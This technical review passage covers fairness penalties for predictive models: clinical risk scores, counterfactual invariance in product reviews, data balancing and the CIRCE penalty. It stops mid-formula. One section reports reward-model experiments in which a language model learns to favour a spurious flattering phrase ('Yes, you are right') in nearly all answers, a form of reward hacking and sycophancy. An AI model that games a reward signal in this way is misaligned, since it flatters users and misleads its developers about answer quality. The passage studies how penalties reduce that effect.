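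The researchers measured fairness on the test patients by the earth mover's distance between each group's scores and those of the whole population. Their results therefore do not depend on a single threshold, unlike the published results for MinDiff.

### Effects on fairness

Without a penalty, the models clearly violated all three criteria. A penalty usually reduced the violation it targeted, and the reduction also appeared in the test patients.

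In one exception, when the team penalized differences between the sexes among readmitted Stanford patients, the equal opportunity violation rose from an already small 0.0056 without a penalty to 0.0069 at λ = 10. The test set contained only about 1,000 readmitted patients, roughly 500 of each sex, so chance may explain some of the increase.

Improving one criterion could help or harm another. For deaths at Stanford, penalizing differences among the patients who died made demographic parity worse for race, sex and age. For readmissions, the same kind of penalty applied by age reduced the demographic parity violation from 0.041 to 0.0010 at λ = 10, but the predictions became much less accurate for every age group. The model was most likely giving nearly everyone the same score.

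The unconditional penalty also had mixed side effects. It improved equal opportunity for race in the Stanford death predictions, but in the insurance data, demographic parity and equal opportunity conflicted when the attribute was sex.

### Effects on accuracy

The main measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scores higher than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For readmission at Stanford, the unpenalized model's AUROC was 0.78 for Asian patients, 0.66 for Black patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.80 for other patients.

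With few exceptions, raising the weight on a conditional penalty steadily lowered predictive performance for every group, including the groups the penalty was meant to protect.

Unconditional penalties were less predictable, with some doing as much damage as the conditional penalties and others very little. For readmission at Stanford, they had little effect on accuracy when the attribute was sex or age. This fits the base rates, since moving groups' scores together does little harm to accuracy when their risks are already similar. Readmission rates were 4.5% for women and 5.7% for men, and between 4.0% and 5.6% for the six age groups.

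In one case an unconditional penalty improved predictions for the worst-served group. At λ = 3.6, the AUROC for readmission among Black patients rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Average precision, which reflects how many of the patients ranked as high-risk are readmitted, rose from 0.15 to 0.17. But the test set included only about 45 readmitted Black patients, which gives an AUROC near 0.66 a standard error of about 0.045. Some of this error cancels because both models were tested on the same patients, but a gain of 0.03 is still weak evidence.

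Pfohl and colleagues also caution that penalties may exaggerate how much model performance fairness sacrifices, compared with methods that impose fairness as a constraint. They did not test those methods.

### Calibration and ranking across groups

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 10% of patients with a score of 0.10 go on to have the event. The unpenalized models were fairly well calibrated within each group. For readmission at Stanford, calibration for each racial group differed from that for the whole population by less than 0.003 on average.

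Calibration within groups generally worsened as the weight on a conditional penalty grew. Unconditional penalties often had comparatively little effect, although in some experiments they worsened calibration by a similar amount. Both types sometimes made calibration differ between groups, and when the effect was large, it was mainly in a few groups.

The base rates explain part of this. A calibrated model's average score in each group equals that group's base rate. At Stanford, 0.7% of patients aged 18 to 29 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. Demographic parity would require the same average score for both groups. If that average were the overall rate of 2.1%, the model would triple the estimated risk of the youngest patients and roughly halve that of the oldest.

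Equalized odds conflicts with calibration too. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if base rates differ between groups, only a perfect score can satisfy equalized odds and mean the same thing in every group. This is a practical problem for a doctor who treats patients above a chosen level of risk, because the same score could mean a 4% risk in one group and a 2% risk in another.

Pfohl and colleagues also measured how the models ranked patients across groups, using xAUC, the probability that a patient from one group who had the event scores higher than a patient from another group who did not. Comparing each group's AUROC can miss errors in this ranking. A model might rank Black patients well among themselves and White patients well among themselves, yet place readmitted Black patients below White patients who were not readmitted. A hospital using these scores to fill 50 places in a follow-up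 programme could then pass over Black patients who would be readmitted in favour of White patients who would not.

Cross-group ranking mostly got worse as λ grew, regardless of the penalty. In some experiments the groups' values converged, rising for at least one group and falling for others. In the experiments on deaths at Stanford, the values converged only with unconditional penalties.

Opinions differ on whether xAUC is worth using. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) reviewed 63 fairness metrics in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*. They recommend comparing AUROC between groups and advise against cross-group versions such as xAUC for now, partly because nobody has validated them in depth for clinical use.

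### Few patients in each outcome class

A conditional penalty divides patients by outcome as well as by group, and some of the resulting subgroups are very small. The Stanford data include 198,644 patients, of whom 7,813 are Black. Of these Black patients, 1.98%, or about 155, died in hospital. A random batch of 256 patients would contain 10 Black patients on average, but only 0.2 who died. About four out of five batches would contain no Black patients who died, and would give no information about how the model scores them.

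Pfohl and colleagues chose batches of 512, the largest size they tried, for predicting deaths at Stanford. Even at that size, a batch would contain an average of 0.4 Black patients who died, and about two-thirds of random batches would contain none. The unconditional penalty uses all the Black patients in a batch, about 20.

A developer can draw patients from the rare cells more often, as Google's MinDiff library does with its separate data streams, so that the penalty has examples to compare at each step. This adds no new patients, however. Only about 125 of the 155 deaths remain for training once the test and validation data are set aside, far fewer than the 5,000 examples per stream that had worked well for MinDiff.

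Small cells also limit which groups a study can consider. Where a racial group had few recorded outcomes, Pfohl and colleagues merged it into "Other". In the Boston data this left only two categories, White and Other, so the experiments could not show how any penalty affected Black patients there.

### Biased outcome labels

Conditional penalties also depend on the recorded outcome being right. Suppose again that the records show a disease in 60 of 100 patients in group 0 and 30 of 100 in group 1. This time, 60 patients in each group are ill, but doctors have missed half of the cases in group 1. Equalized odds, measured against the records, then penalizes a model that finds everyone who is ill but not a model that reproduces the records, because the 30 missed cases count as false positives.

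| Model | Gap in mean score, all patients | Gap among recorded positives | Gap among recorded negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Finds everyone who is ill | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |

The 0.43 comes from the 30 undiagnosed patients among the 70 recorded negatives in group 1. The conditional penalty treats their correct high scores as unfair, so it favors the model that repeats the doctors' mistakes, while the unconditional penalty favors the correct model. If the records were accurate, the unconditional penalty would push the model towards errors. Accurate records and records with missed diagnoses would look identical here, so a developer cannot determine from the data alone which penalty to use.

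In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) deliberately created biased labels. An image segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to an object, and is trained on outlines drawn by people. Using 30,000 photographs of faces, the researchers shrank the outlines for some of the women and left the men's unchanged. Since they had the original outlines, they could compare the apparent fairness gap with the true one. They measured accuracy by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and reference outlines divided by the total area the two cover.

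As the share of women's outlines that were altered rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in overlap between men and women grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points when measured against the original outlines. Measured against the biased labels, the gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, so an auditor with only those labels would have seen an improvement.

With half of the women's outlines altered, fairness penalties did not reduce the true gap, which was 5.5 points without a penalty, 5.6 with a demographic parity penalty and 5.7 with an equalized odds penalty calculated from the biased labels. On images of skin lesions, where the researchers had assigned looser outlines to half of the images of darker skin, the penalties reduced the gap from 19.6 points to about 14, while average overlap fell from 81.7% to just under 80%. The true gap is less certain in that dataset because it has no single correct outline for each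 lesion.

Parikh and colleagues did better by modeling the difference in labeling. They gave the network each person's group during training, ignored the unreliable edges of the outlines for the affected group, and then had the network draw every outline in the style of the better-labeled group. This cut the gap on faces to 0.5 points when half the women's outlines were altered, and from 21.0 to about 9 when all of them were. The method requires someone to know which group has the better labels, or to guess it from the training losses.

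Evidence from outlines applies only loosely to hospital risk scores. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports more direct evidence from classifiers trained on data with different degrees of label bias. Unfairness grew with label bias in every experiment, and label bias had a considerably larger effect than having too few examples of a group. It especially affected the disadvantaged group's true positive rate.

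Matos and colleagues describe a model, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and others in 2019, that used health-care costs to predict which US patients would need more care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because costs also reflect unequal access to care. Matos and colleagues advise using metrics based on outcomes only if the recorded outcomes are an acceptable reference. They favor metrics that ignore outcomes if the records may reflect inequities that a model should not reinforce. The same reasoning applies to choosing between conditional and unconditional penalties.

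### Fairness and the treatment of patients

Pfohl and colleagues doubt that any of the three criteria can establish whether a clinical model is fair. The criteria use only predictions, recorded outcomes and group labels. They don't account for how the inequalities in the data arose or what a hospital does with a score. Being flagged as high-risk helps a patient if it leads to a home visit, but may harm them if it leads to an unnecessary procedure.

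The criteria also treat all sensitive attributes alike. Pfohl and colleagues argue that differences by race should be attributed mainly to systemic racism, while differences by sex may partly reflect physiology. They recommend involving patients and community groups in designing models, and accept that the result may be a decision not to use an algorithm. They still think fairness metrics can be useful for auditing, as long as people can relate the metrics to the effects of the treatment that follows.

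Pfohl, now at Google Research, has continued this argument with Harris and other colleagues. They show that even a model that predicts as well as possible for every group will generally perform differently across groups, because the groups' risks are distributed differently. They recommend adjusting for these differences in risk before comparing groups. Their conclusions assume that the data are representative, that the labels are accurate, and that predicting well for everyone serves the goal of fairness. The ethics framework *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* likewise treats some differences in performance as more important than others.

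*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examined UTICalc, which estimates the risk that a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection and helps doctors decide whether to collect urine with a catheter. A 2022 revision, made on grounds of fairness, removed race from the model's inputs and added the duration of fever and any history of infection. The new version came significantly closer to equal opportunity between Black and other children.

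Anderson and colleagues then estimated the consequences using a decision tree that covered catheterization, antibiotics and resistant infections, and derived the value of each course of events from its cost. Among 112 Black children, the revision added 27 recommendations for catheterization and removed 7. Among 180 other children, it added 8 and removed 35. The average value of the outcomes barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499 on their scale.

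The difference in value between the two groups fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068, a change the study reports as not significant (p = 0.44). That p-value is hard to reconcile with the reported spread of the change, 0.0027, which is about a third of its size. The study therefore does not rule out a benefit, but it shows that a clear gain in equal opportunity can come with a much less certain gain for patients.

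Matos and colleagues also want fairness assessments to focus on what happens to patients. They advise against equalized odds as a metric because combining two error rates makes it hard to interpret. In their view, developers should aim for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of parity regardless of the consequences. That standard would count against the conditional penalties at Stanford that made predictions worse for everyone. Of the 63 metrics they reviewed, only one measured clinical utility, the balance of benefit and harm from decisions based on a model.

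## The product-review experiments: when each penalty is the right one

Pfohl and colleagues compared unconditional and conditional penalties but had no rule for choosing between them, and the example of missed diagnoses showed that such a rule cannot be derived from the data alone. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proposed that the right penalty depends on whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. They tested this rule mainly on Amazon product reviews, so the attribute A is usually a property of a text, such as its sentiment, rather than a person's group.

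### Counterfactual invariance

Developers often stress-test a text classifier by changing a detail that should not matter. A program that finds "tasty Mexican food" positive should find "tasty Indian food" equally positive. Veitch and colleagues turned this into a definition. Let X(a) be the input as it would have been if A had taken the value a and all else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to A if

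f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)) for every pair of values a and a′

This must hold for each case separately, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare whole groups.

When A is a protected attribute, the condition amounts to *counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and others introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A bank would satisfy it if each applicant's score would have been the same had they belonged to another group. It can be hard to say what belonging to another group would mean for a person. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask what would have to differ for him to be White. Perhaps only his parents would have been White, or his grandparents too, and he might have grown up in another neighborhood. They leave the question open. Changing a word in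 a review raises fewer such problems.

A dataset records each case with only one value of A, so nobody can check the condition directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore looked for consequences of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data.

### Two causal structures

Suppose a model reads product reviews and predicts whether shoppers will vote them helpful. Shoppers read a review before they vote, so the text causes the label Y, which makes this a *causal* prediction task. The attribute A is the review's sentiment, and the causal graph is A → text → Y. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should not change the prediction.

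Predicting a reviewer's star rating from the text of a film review is an *anti-causal* task. The reviewer's opinion came first and shaped the text, so the label causes the features. Here A is the film's genre, and replacing the comic actor Adam Sandler with Hugh Grant, known for romances, in a review should not change the prediction. The causal graph is Y → text ← A.

In both tasks, A and Y may also be associated for reasons outside the text. With *confounding*, a hidden third factor affects both. For example, people may write more cheerful reviews of books than of clothes, and book buyers may be more likely to click "helpful". With *selection*, a case enters the data only if A and Y meet some condition. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict rating in the dataset even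 if it doesn't elsewhere.

Veitch and colleagues divide the features into a part that A does not influence (the unaffected part), a part with no causal link to Y, and a remainder linked to both A and Y. An invariant predictor can use only the unaffected part. The causal structure determines whether the predictor's scores are independent of A.

### Why the right condition changes

For the helpful votes, suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, and half of each group is detailed. Sentiment doesn't influence detail, so detail is the unaffected part. Because the positive reviews are mostly of books, 90% of the detailed positive reviews and 50% of the vague ones get a helpful vote, compared with 50% and 10% of the negative ones. The best invariant model scores every detailed review 0.7 and every vague one 0.3.

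The average score is 0.5 for both sentiments, so demographic parity holds. Among helpful reviews, the average is 0.56 for positive reviews and 0.63 for negative ones. Negative reviews usually needed detail to be voted helpful, while generous book buyers gave helpful votes to many vague positive reviews. Comparing only helpful reviews therefore creates a link between detail and sentiment that is absent from the full data. The vote is a collider, which is a variable with two separate causes.

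In the film example, suppose reviewers liked 70 of 100 romantic comedies and 30 of 100 horror films. In both genres, 80% of favorable reviews and 20% of unfavorable ones contain praise. The best invariant model scores a review 0.8 if it contains praise and 0.2 if it does not. The average score is 0.57 for romantic comedies and 0.43 for horror films because reviewers liked more of the comedies. Among the films they liked, the average is 0.68 for both genres, and among the others it is 0.32 for both.

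| Task | Gap in mean score, all cases | Gap among Y = 1 | Gap among Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes (causal, confounded) | 0 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Star ratings (anti-causal) | 0.144 | 0 | 0 |

Both models are perfectly invariant, but the conditional penalty would make the first less invariant, and the unconditional penalty would make the second less invariant.

Theorem 3.2 in Veitch and colleagues' paper gives the general result. An invariant predictor satisfies:

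- f ⟂ A | Y, if the task is anti-causal;
- f ⟂ A, if the task is causal and the association between A and Y may involve confounding but not selection;
- f ⟂ A | Y, if the task is causal, the association may involve selection but not confounding, and it is purely spurious.

"Purely spurious" means that once A and the unaffected part are known, the rest of the text gives no further information about Y. The proof traces the paths that connect the unaffected part to A in the causal diagram. In the third case, selection connects them only through Y, so holding Y fixed breaks the connection. If A influenced Y through some other part of the text, holding Y fixed would create a new connection, as it did with the helpful votes.

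A developer therefore adds the unconditional penalty in the causal, confounded case and the conditional penalty in the other two. Veitch and colleagues also note that if A is a protected attribute, the theorem's two conditions are demographic parity and equalized odds, so counterfactual fairness implies one or the other, depending on the causal structure. They suggest treating counterfactual fairness as the basic idea and using the causal structure to choose the group criterion, but they leave open whether this is ethically sound. The choice matters because the two criteria generally conflict when base rates differ.

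Anthis and Veitch extended the remark to biased data. They show that counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity if the recorded label is wrong more often for one group, as with the missed diagnoses, and to equalized odds if the label and the group affect who enters the data. They tested this on the Adult census data, with an invented attribute and deliberately biased labels. Their counterfactually fair model was 77.0% accurate on the biased data, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary model. On unbiased data it was more accurate, at 82.0% against 80.3%. Its demographic parity gap was 0.0005 and its equalized odds gap was 0.09. They built the model by averaging predictions over both values of the attribute, without a penalty, so the results support the choice of criterion but don't test training with a penalty.

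### The Amazon experiments

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned Google's language model BERT with each penalty in turn. They computed the penalties using MMD with a Gaussian kernel on the logs of the predicted probabilities. The penalty weights ranged from 0 to 128, and each batch had 1,024 texts.

The first experiment used an artificial attribute so that the researchers could create true counterfactuals. They took 100,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, flipped a coin for each, and added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". The model predicted whether the review gave four or five stars, an anti-causal task. The researchers resampled the data so that the coin matched the label only 30% of the time, which made the suffix a useful clue. They then swapped the suffixes to measure how much each model relied on them.

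The conditional penalty reduced the share of flipped predictions to 1.4%, with little loss of accuracy. The unconditional penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best, and strong versions made the model much less accurate. With about 3,700 test reviews, the difference is roughly 50 flipped predictions, more than chance would easily explain.

The next experiments used sentiment itself, with the star rating as a proxy. In the causal task, the model was trained on about 58,000 reviews to predict helpful votes. In the anti-causal task, it was trained on about 158,000 to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing". Veitch and colleagues arranged the data so that 30% of positive reviews had label 1 and 30% of negative reviews had label 0. A model could therefore be right 70% of the time by predicting 0 for every positive review and 1 for every negative one.

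The researchers stress-tested the models by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the change in both tasks, but the unconditional penalty made the model more sensitive in the anti-causal task. This is probably because the share of products with the tag differed between the two sentiments, so the model had to detect the sentiment and compensate for it to equalize the average scores.

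They then varied the association in the test data from its training value of 0.3. At 0.8, predicting the opposite of the sentiment is right only 20% of the time. The unpenalized models lost accuracy sharply as the association rose towards 0.8, and in the causal task the model did worse than chance. The models with the matching penalty held up best, but were somewhat less accurate at 0.3 because they did not use the association.

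The causal data were partly artificial. Veitch and colleagues created the association between sentiment and label by requiring different numbers of votes for positive and negative reviews to be labeled "helpful". The label therefore depended directly on sentiment, with no hidden common cause. The argument for the unconditional penalty still applies because the label is still a collider, but the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty works under natural confounding.

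Another test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Contradictions contain words such as "not" unusually often. The task is anti-causal because annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination of label and negation, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The unconditional penalty did no better than training without a penalty. When the weight on the penalty was too large, the model gave every pair the same label, and accuracy on the worst combination fell to zero.

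### When the association changes

Veitch and colleagues also proved when invariance protects a model against a changed association. They assume that the causal relationships and the overall share of each label stay the same, and that only the confounder's distribution or the selection rule changes. The invariant predictor with the lowest loss on the training data then has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor on the new data, if one of these holds:

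- the task is anti-causal;
- the task is causal, there is no confounding, and the association is purely spurious;
- the task is causal, there is no selection, the association is purely spurious, and the confounder's effect on the label simply adds to that of the unaffected part.

The film example meets the first condition. If reviewers in the new data liked 30 romantic comedies and 70 horror films, half of all reviews would still be favorable and 80% of those would still contain praise, so a score of 0.8 for praise would still be right. The third condition rules out cases in which the confounder changes how a feature relates to the label. If book buyers reward detail and clothing buyers do not, a model trained mostly on book reviews will score clothing reviews inaccurately. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes a similar point, that the best predictor can change even when the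 causal mechanism does not, if some of the label's causes are hidden.

The best invariant predictor may be worse than one that uses A. Suppose the only feature is 1 when both A and Y are 1, and 0 otherwise. An invariant predictor must ignore this feature and give every example the same score, even though a value of 1 guarantees that Y is 1 in any data. Veitch and colleagues show that invariance gives the best worst-case performance when the association is purely spurious and each value of A occurs with more than one label.

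*Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) gives a related guarantee without using counterfactuals. A model's loss on new data is a weighted average of its losses in the four combinations of group and label. In an anti-causal task, a change in the association between group and label alters only the groups' weights within each label. Equalized odds on the scores makes the groups' losses equal within each label, so these weights no longer affect the average. The guarantee is only that the loss will not change, so a useless model that gives everyone the same score also satisfies it.

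They tested this by training a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. In six test sets, this share ranged from 10% to 95%. The network without a penalty had the highest AUROC when the association between sex and pneumonia was the same as in training, but its AUROC fell quickly as the association weakened or reversed. The unconditional penalty overcorrected, so the network learned to use sex in the opposite direction. The conditional penalty reduced the network's reliance on sex but didn't eliminate it.

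Small batches probably explain much of that shortfall. A batch of 64 X-rays contained on average about two men with pneumonia, and the MMD estimated on the training data did not reliably predict the MMD on test data. Makar and D'Amour obtained better fairness and robustness by weighting each X-ray by P(Y)P(A)/P(Y, A) and applying an unconditional penalty to the weighted data. The weights make sex and pneumonia independent. A man with pneumonia gets a weight of 6.6 and a healthy man 0.7. Such weights are unstable too when the groups are very unequal. Makar and D'Amour suggest switching to the weighted penalty if the conditional MMD differs greatly between training and validation data.

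Neither guarantee covers every change between hospitals. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) concludes that when several relationships change at once, the methods it reviews produce insufficient or trivial predictors.

### Balancing the data as well

A developer can also *balance* the training data by resampling or reweighting it until A and Y are independent. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) examined how well this works alone and combined with a penalty. In the table, the "matching" penalty is the one Veitch and colleagues recommend for the structure.

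| Task | Balancing alone | Matching penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal, one attribute | Works | Works | Works |
| Causal, confounded | Stable but less accurate | Works | Penalty discards useful information |
| Anti-causal, with a second hidden factor | Fails | Fails | Can be worse than balancing alone |
| Anti-causal, with features that mix A and Y | Fails | Works | Better than balancing alone |

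In the causal case with the helpful votes, the unconditional penalty pushes the model away from the invariant one. Originally, half of the reviews of each sentiment are detailed. Balancing gives more weight to unhelpful positive reviews and helpful negative ones until half of each sentiment is helpful, which leaves 40% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones detailed. The invariant model's average scores then differ by 0.076.

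Schrouff and colleagues found this pattern in Amazon reviews with artificial suffixes. Balancing raised accuracy on the worst-off group from 9% to 40% on test data without the association. But on data like the training data, the model was 57% accurate, compared with 66% for a model trained on data balanced by label alone. Applying the unconditional penalty to the original data made accuracy much steadier across different associations. After balancing, moderate penalty weights made accuracy less steady, and it was lower overall.

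In an anti-causal task, by contrast, a penalty can undo the benefits of balancing the data. Schrouff and colleagues added two artificial marks to images of handwritten digits and balanced the data on only one mark. When they added a conditional penalty, accuracy on the worst-off group fell to chance, probably because the network relied entirely on the other mark.

They also trained a network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with perceived gender as the attribute.

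| Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 79% | 31% | 0.243 |
| Balanced data | 84% | 67% | 0.125 |
| Original data, conditional penalty | 81% | 15% | 0.001 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the gap, but the network trained with it was the worst of the three for the group it served least well. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy and the fairness gap could easily have chosen that network. Schrouff and colleagues suspect another hidden factor.

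Balancing may be the only remedy in models that learn a task from labeled examples in their input, without further training. *Entangled by Design* (2026) reports that regularization cannot eliminate such a model's reliance on a spurious feature as long as the feature correlates with the label in those examples.

### Equal distributions without invariance

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed how far from invariant a model that meets the conditions can be. Suppose a model flags half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. It might flag the same reviews regardless of sentiment, so changing the sentiment would never change a decision. Or it might flag one half of the reviews only when they are positive and the other half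 only when they are negative, so changing the sentiment would change every decision. The flag is independent of sentiment in both cases, and we cannot tell them apart from observational data.

Fawkes and Evans proved that no set of independence conditions limits the share of decisions that would change. The flagging rate can limit it. If a model flags 90% of each group, at most 20% of its decisions could change. They also proved that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant function can use only variables that A does not influence, so it must be constant if A influences everything. This is a serious difficulty for counterfactual fairness because many researchers argue that race or sex influences almost every recorded fact about a person.

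In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022), Rosenblatt and Witter argued that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent. Silva (2024) gave a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*. A feature follows a bell curve in each group, and the score is how many standard deviations a person is above or below their group's average. Both groups have the same score distribution, so demographic parity holds. But an applicant who is one standard deviation above the average in her own group might have been exactly average in the other, which would change her score and violate counterfactual fairness. Whether her score would change depends on how closely her feature values in the two groups are related, and no experiment can reveal this because nobody observes both. The criteria coincide only under strong assumptions,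 such as that changing group would shift everyone's feature by the same amount.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in its model of university admissions without confounding. In that model, a clear difference in admission rates between groups would therefore rule out counterfactual fairness, but equal rates would not prove it.

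Anthis and Veitch obtain a full equivalence by assuming *faithfulness*, which means that no causal effects cancel exactly. This assumption may be reasonable for naturally occurring data, but training with a penalty favors models that produce this kind of cancellation. The X-ray network trained with the unconditional penalty did something close to this when it used sex in reverse to offset a real difference in pneumonia rates.

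The strongest evidence for the penalties is that Veitch and colleagues measured invariance directly, by changing suffixes and adjectives in the reviews, and the matching penalty improved it. Developers who can create such pairs of original and altered text should therefore test the finished model on them. When such pairs can't be created, as with a person's race, a small fairness gap is weak evidence of whether individual predictions would change if the attribute did.

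### Penalties on reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied the same two penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that further training can favor the better ones. In one experiment, each training pair had a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer began "Yes, you are right" in 80% of pairs, and the rejected answer did in the other 20%. They then trained a language model with each reward model and measured the share of test questions for which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The share was 92.7% without a penalty, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one.

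Wang and colleagues' data seem to fit the conditional case, although their causal diagram implied the unconditional penalty. They attached the phrase according to whether an answer was preferred, so 80% of the answers with the phrase were good, compared with 20% of those without it. A reward model that recognizes good answers must then score the two sets differently on average, which the unconditional penalty discourages. On this reading, the experiment supports the rule, and the apparent failure of the theory comes from a mistake in the diagram.

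The other results were mixed. In film reviews where a topic such as music predicted the sentiment, the conditional penalty reduced the bias more than the unconditional penalty did, but it lowered average accuracy from 74% to about 60%, while the unconditional penalty raised it to 88%. In a test of discrimination by gender, race and age, the average bias score was 0.121 without a penalty, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. When data have many natural sources of association, it is hard to say in advance which diagram is right.

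### Evidence beyond a single dataset

Several newer methods are meant to overcome the limits of observational data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to write approximate counterfactual answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality. It also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, to train the reward model not to reward features such as bullet points when the content is irrelevant. This teaches invariance directly, but it depends on the quality of the rewritten answers.

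Other methods use data from several settings. Jiang and Veitch's *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) addresses anti-causal tasks where A is not recorded. Their network learns one set of features that should stay reliable in every setting and another that may change between settings, with a penalty that discourages dependence between the two sets given the label. This conditional independence is again necessary but not sufficient. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proves that a model can isolate the features free of spurious influence, provided that the spurious ones respond strongly enough to a recorded attribute. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, observational data and two additional settings are enough to determine counterfactuals.

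*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that removing spurious features is statistically impossible if the settings are too similar. Its general condition requires at least 11 settings when the spurious features can vary in ten independent directions, although fewer can suffice if the variation has a simpler structure. A bank with records from one country and one period would have only one setting.

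## The CIRCE penalty: conditioning on a label with many values

Conditional penalties are simplest when the outcome is yes or no, but many outcomes take more values. A bank might predict what share of a loan an applicant will repay, and a recruitment service might sort biographies into dozens of occupations. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) designed a penalty for such outcomes, called CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*.

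### Few cases share an outcome

With a yes/no outcome, a batch of 256 loans splits into repayers and defaulters, and the larger groups usually have enough people in each part to compare. If the outcome is the exact share of the loan repaid, hardly any two applicants in the batch have the same value. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* that a continuous outcome leaves only one observation at each value. If only one applicant repaid 73.4% of a loan, that applicant's score isn't enough to tell whether the groups' scores differ at that value.

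The bank could sort the outcomes into ten bins, but a group that makes up 4% of applicants would then have about one member per bin in each batch. Wider bins hold more people but mix those who should get different scores. If one bin held everyone who repaid more than half, and those people repaid 60% on average in one group and 90% in the other, accurate scores would incur a penalty within that bin.

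Methods for continuous outcomes must therefore assume that people with similar outcomes are comparable. Earlier kernel methods did this by fitting a regression that predicts the scores from the outcome. The network's scores change at every training step, so these methods must refit the regression on each batch of only a few hundred cases.

### Subtracting what the outcome predicts

CIRCE avoids the refitting by using a result that J. J. Daudin proved in 1980. Take any function h of the attribute A and the outcome Y, and subtract its average among people with the same outcome. The remainder is a residual, the part of h that the outcome does not predict. The condition f ⟂ A | Y holds if and only if

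E[g(f) × (h(A, Y) − E[h(A, Y) | Y])] = 0

for every g and h (with finite variance), where E is an average over the population.

If the score and the attribute are independent given the outcome, the residual averages zero at every combination of score and outcome, so the product also averages zero. For the converse, let h be a function of the attribute multiplied by a function that is 1 in a narrow range of outcomes and 0 elsewhere. The equation then means that the score does not help predict the residual within that range. If this is true for every range and every choice of functions, the score and the attribute are independent given the outcome.

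Only the attribute needs this correction. Its residual averages zero at every outcome, so also subtracting the score's average at each outcome would not change the result. Training does not change the recorded attributes and outcomes, so a developer can estimate the part subtracted from the attribute once, beforehand.

### An example with four loans

Suppose people who repay more are more often in group 1. Among those who repaid 20% of their loan, 20% are in group 1, and among those who repaid 80%, 80% are. The regression has learned this relationship exactly. Model 1 predicts every repayment perfectly, and model 2 makes the same predictions but adds 0.1 for members of group 1.

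| Share repaid | Group | Predicted group | Residual | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The average of score times residual is (−0.04 + 0.24 − 0.36 + 0.16) / 4 = 0 for model 1 and (−0.04 + 0.30 − 0.36 + 0.18) / 4 = 0.02 for model 2, so the calculation detects the bonus even though no two applicants have the same outcome. An unconditional penalty would also penalize model 1, because the covariance between its scores and the group is 0.05.

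This simple average can miss violations. Suppose a third model adds 0.1 for the group 1 member who repaid 40% and subtracts 0.3 for the one who repaid 80%. The two changes cancel because 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2 × 0.3, so the average is zero again. CIRCE uses kernels, the similarity functions behind MMD, to catch such cases.

### The formula and the training procedure

For a batch of B cases, the penalty is

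CIRCE = 1/(B(B − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) × k(yᵢ, yⱼ) × cᵢⱼ

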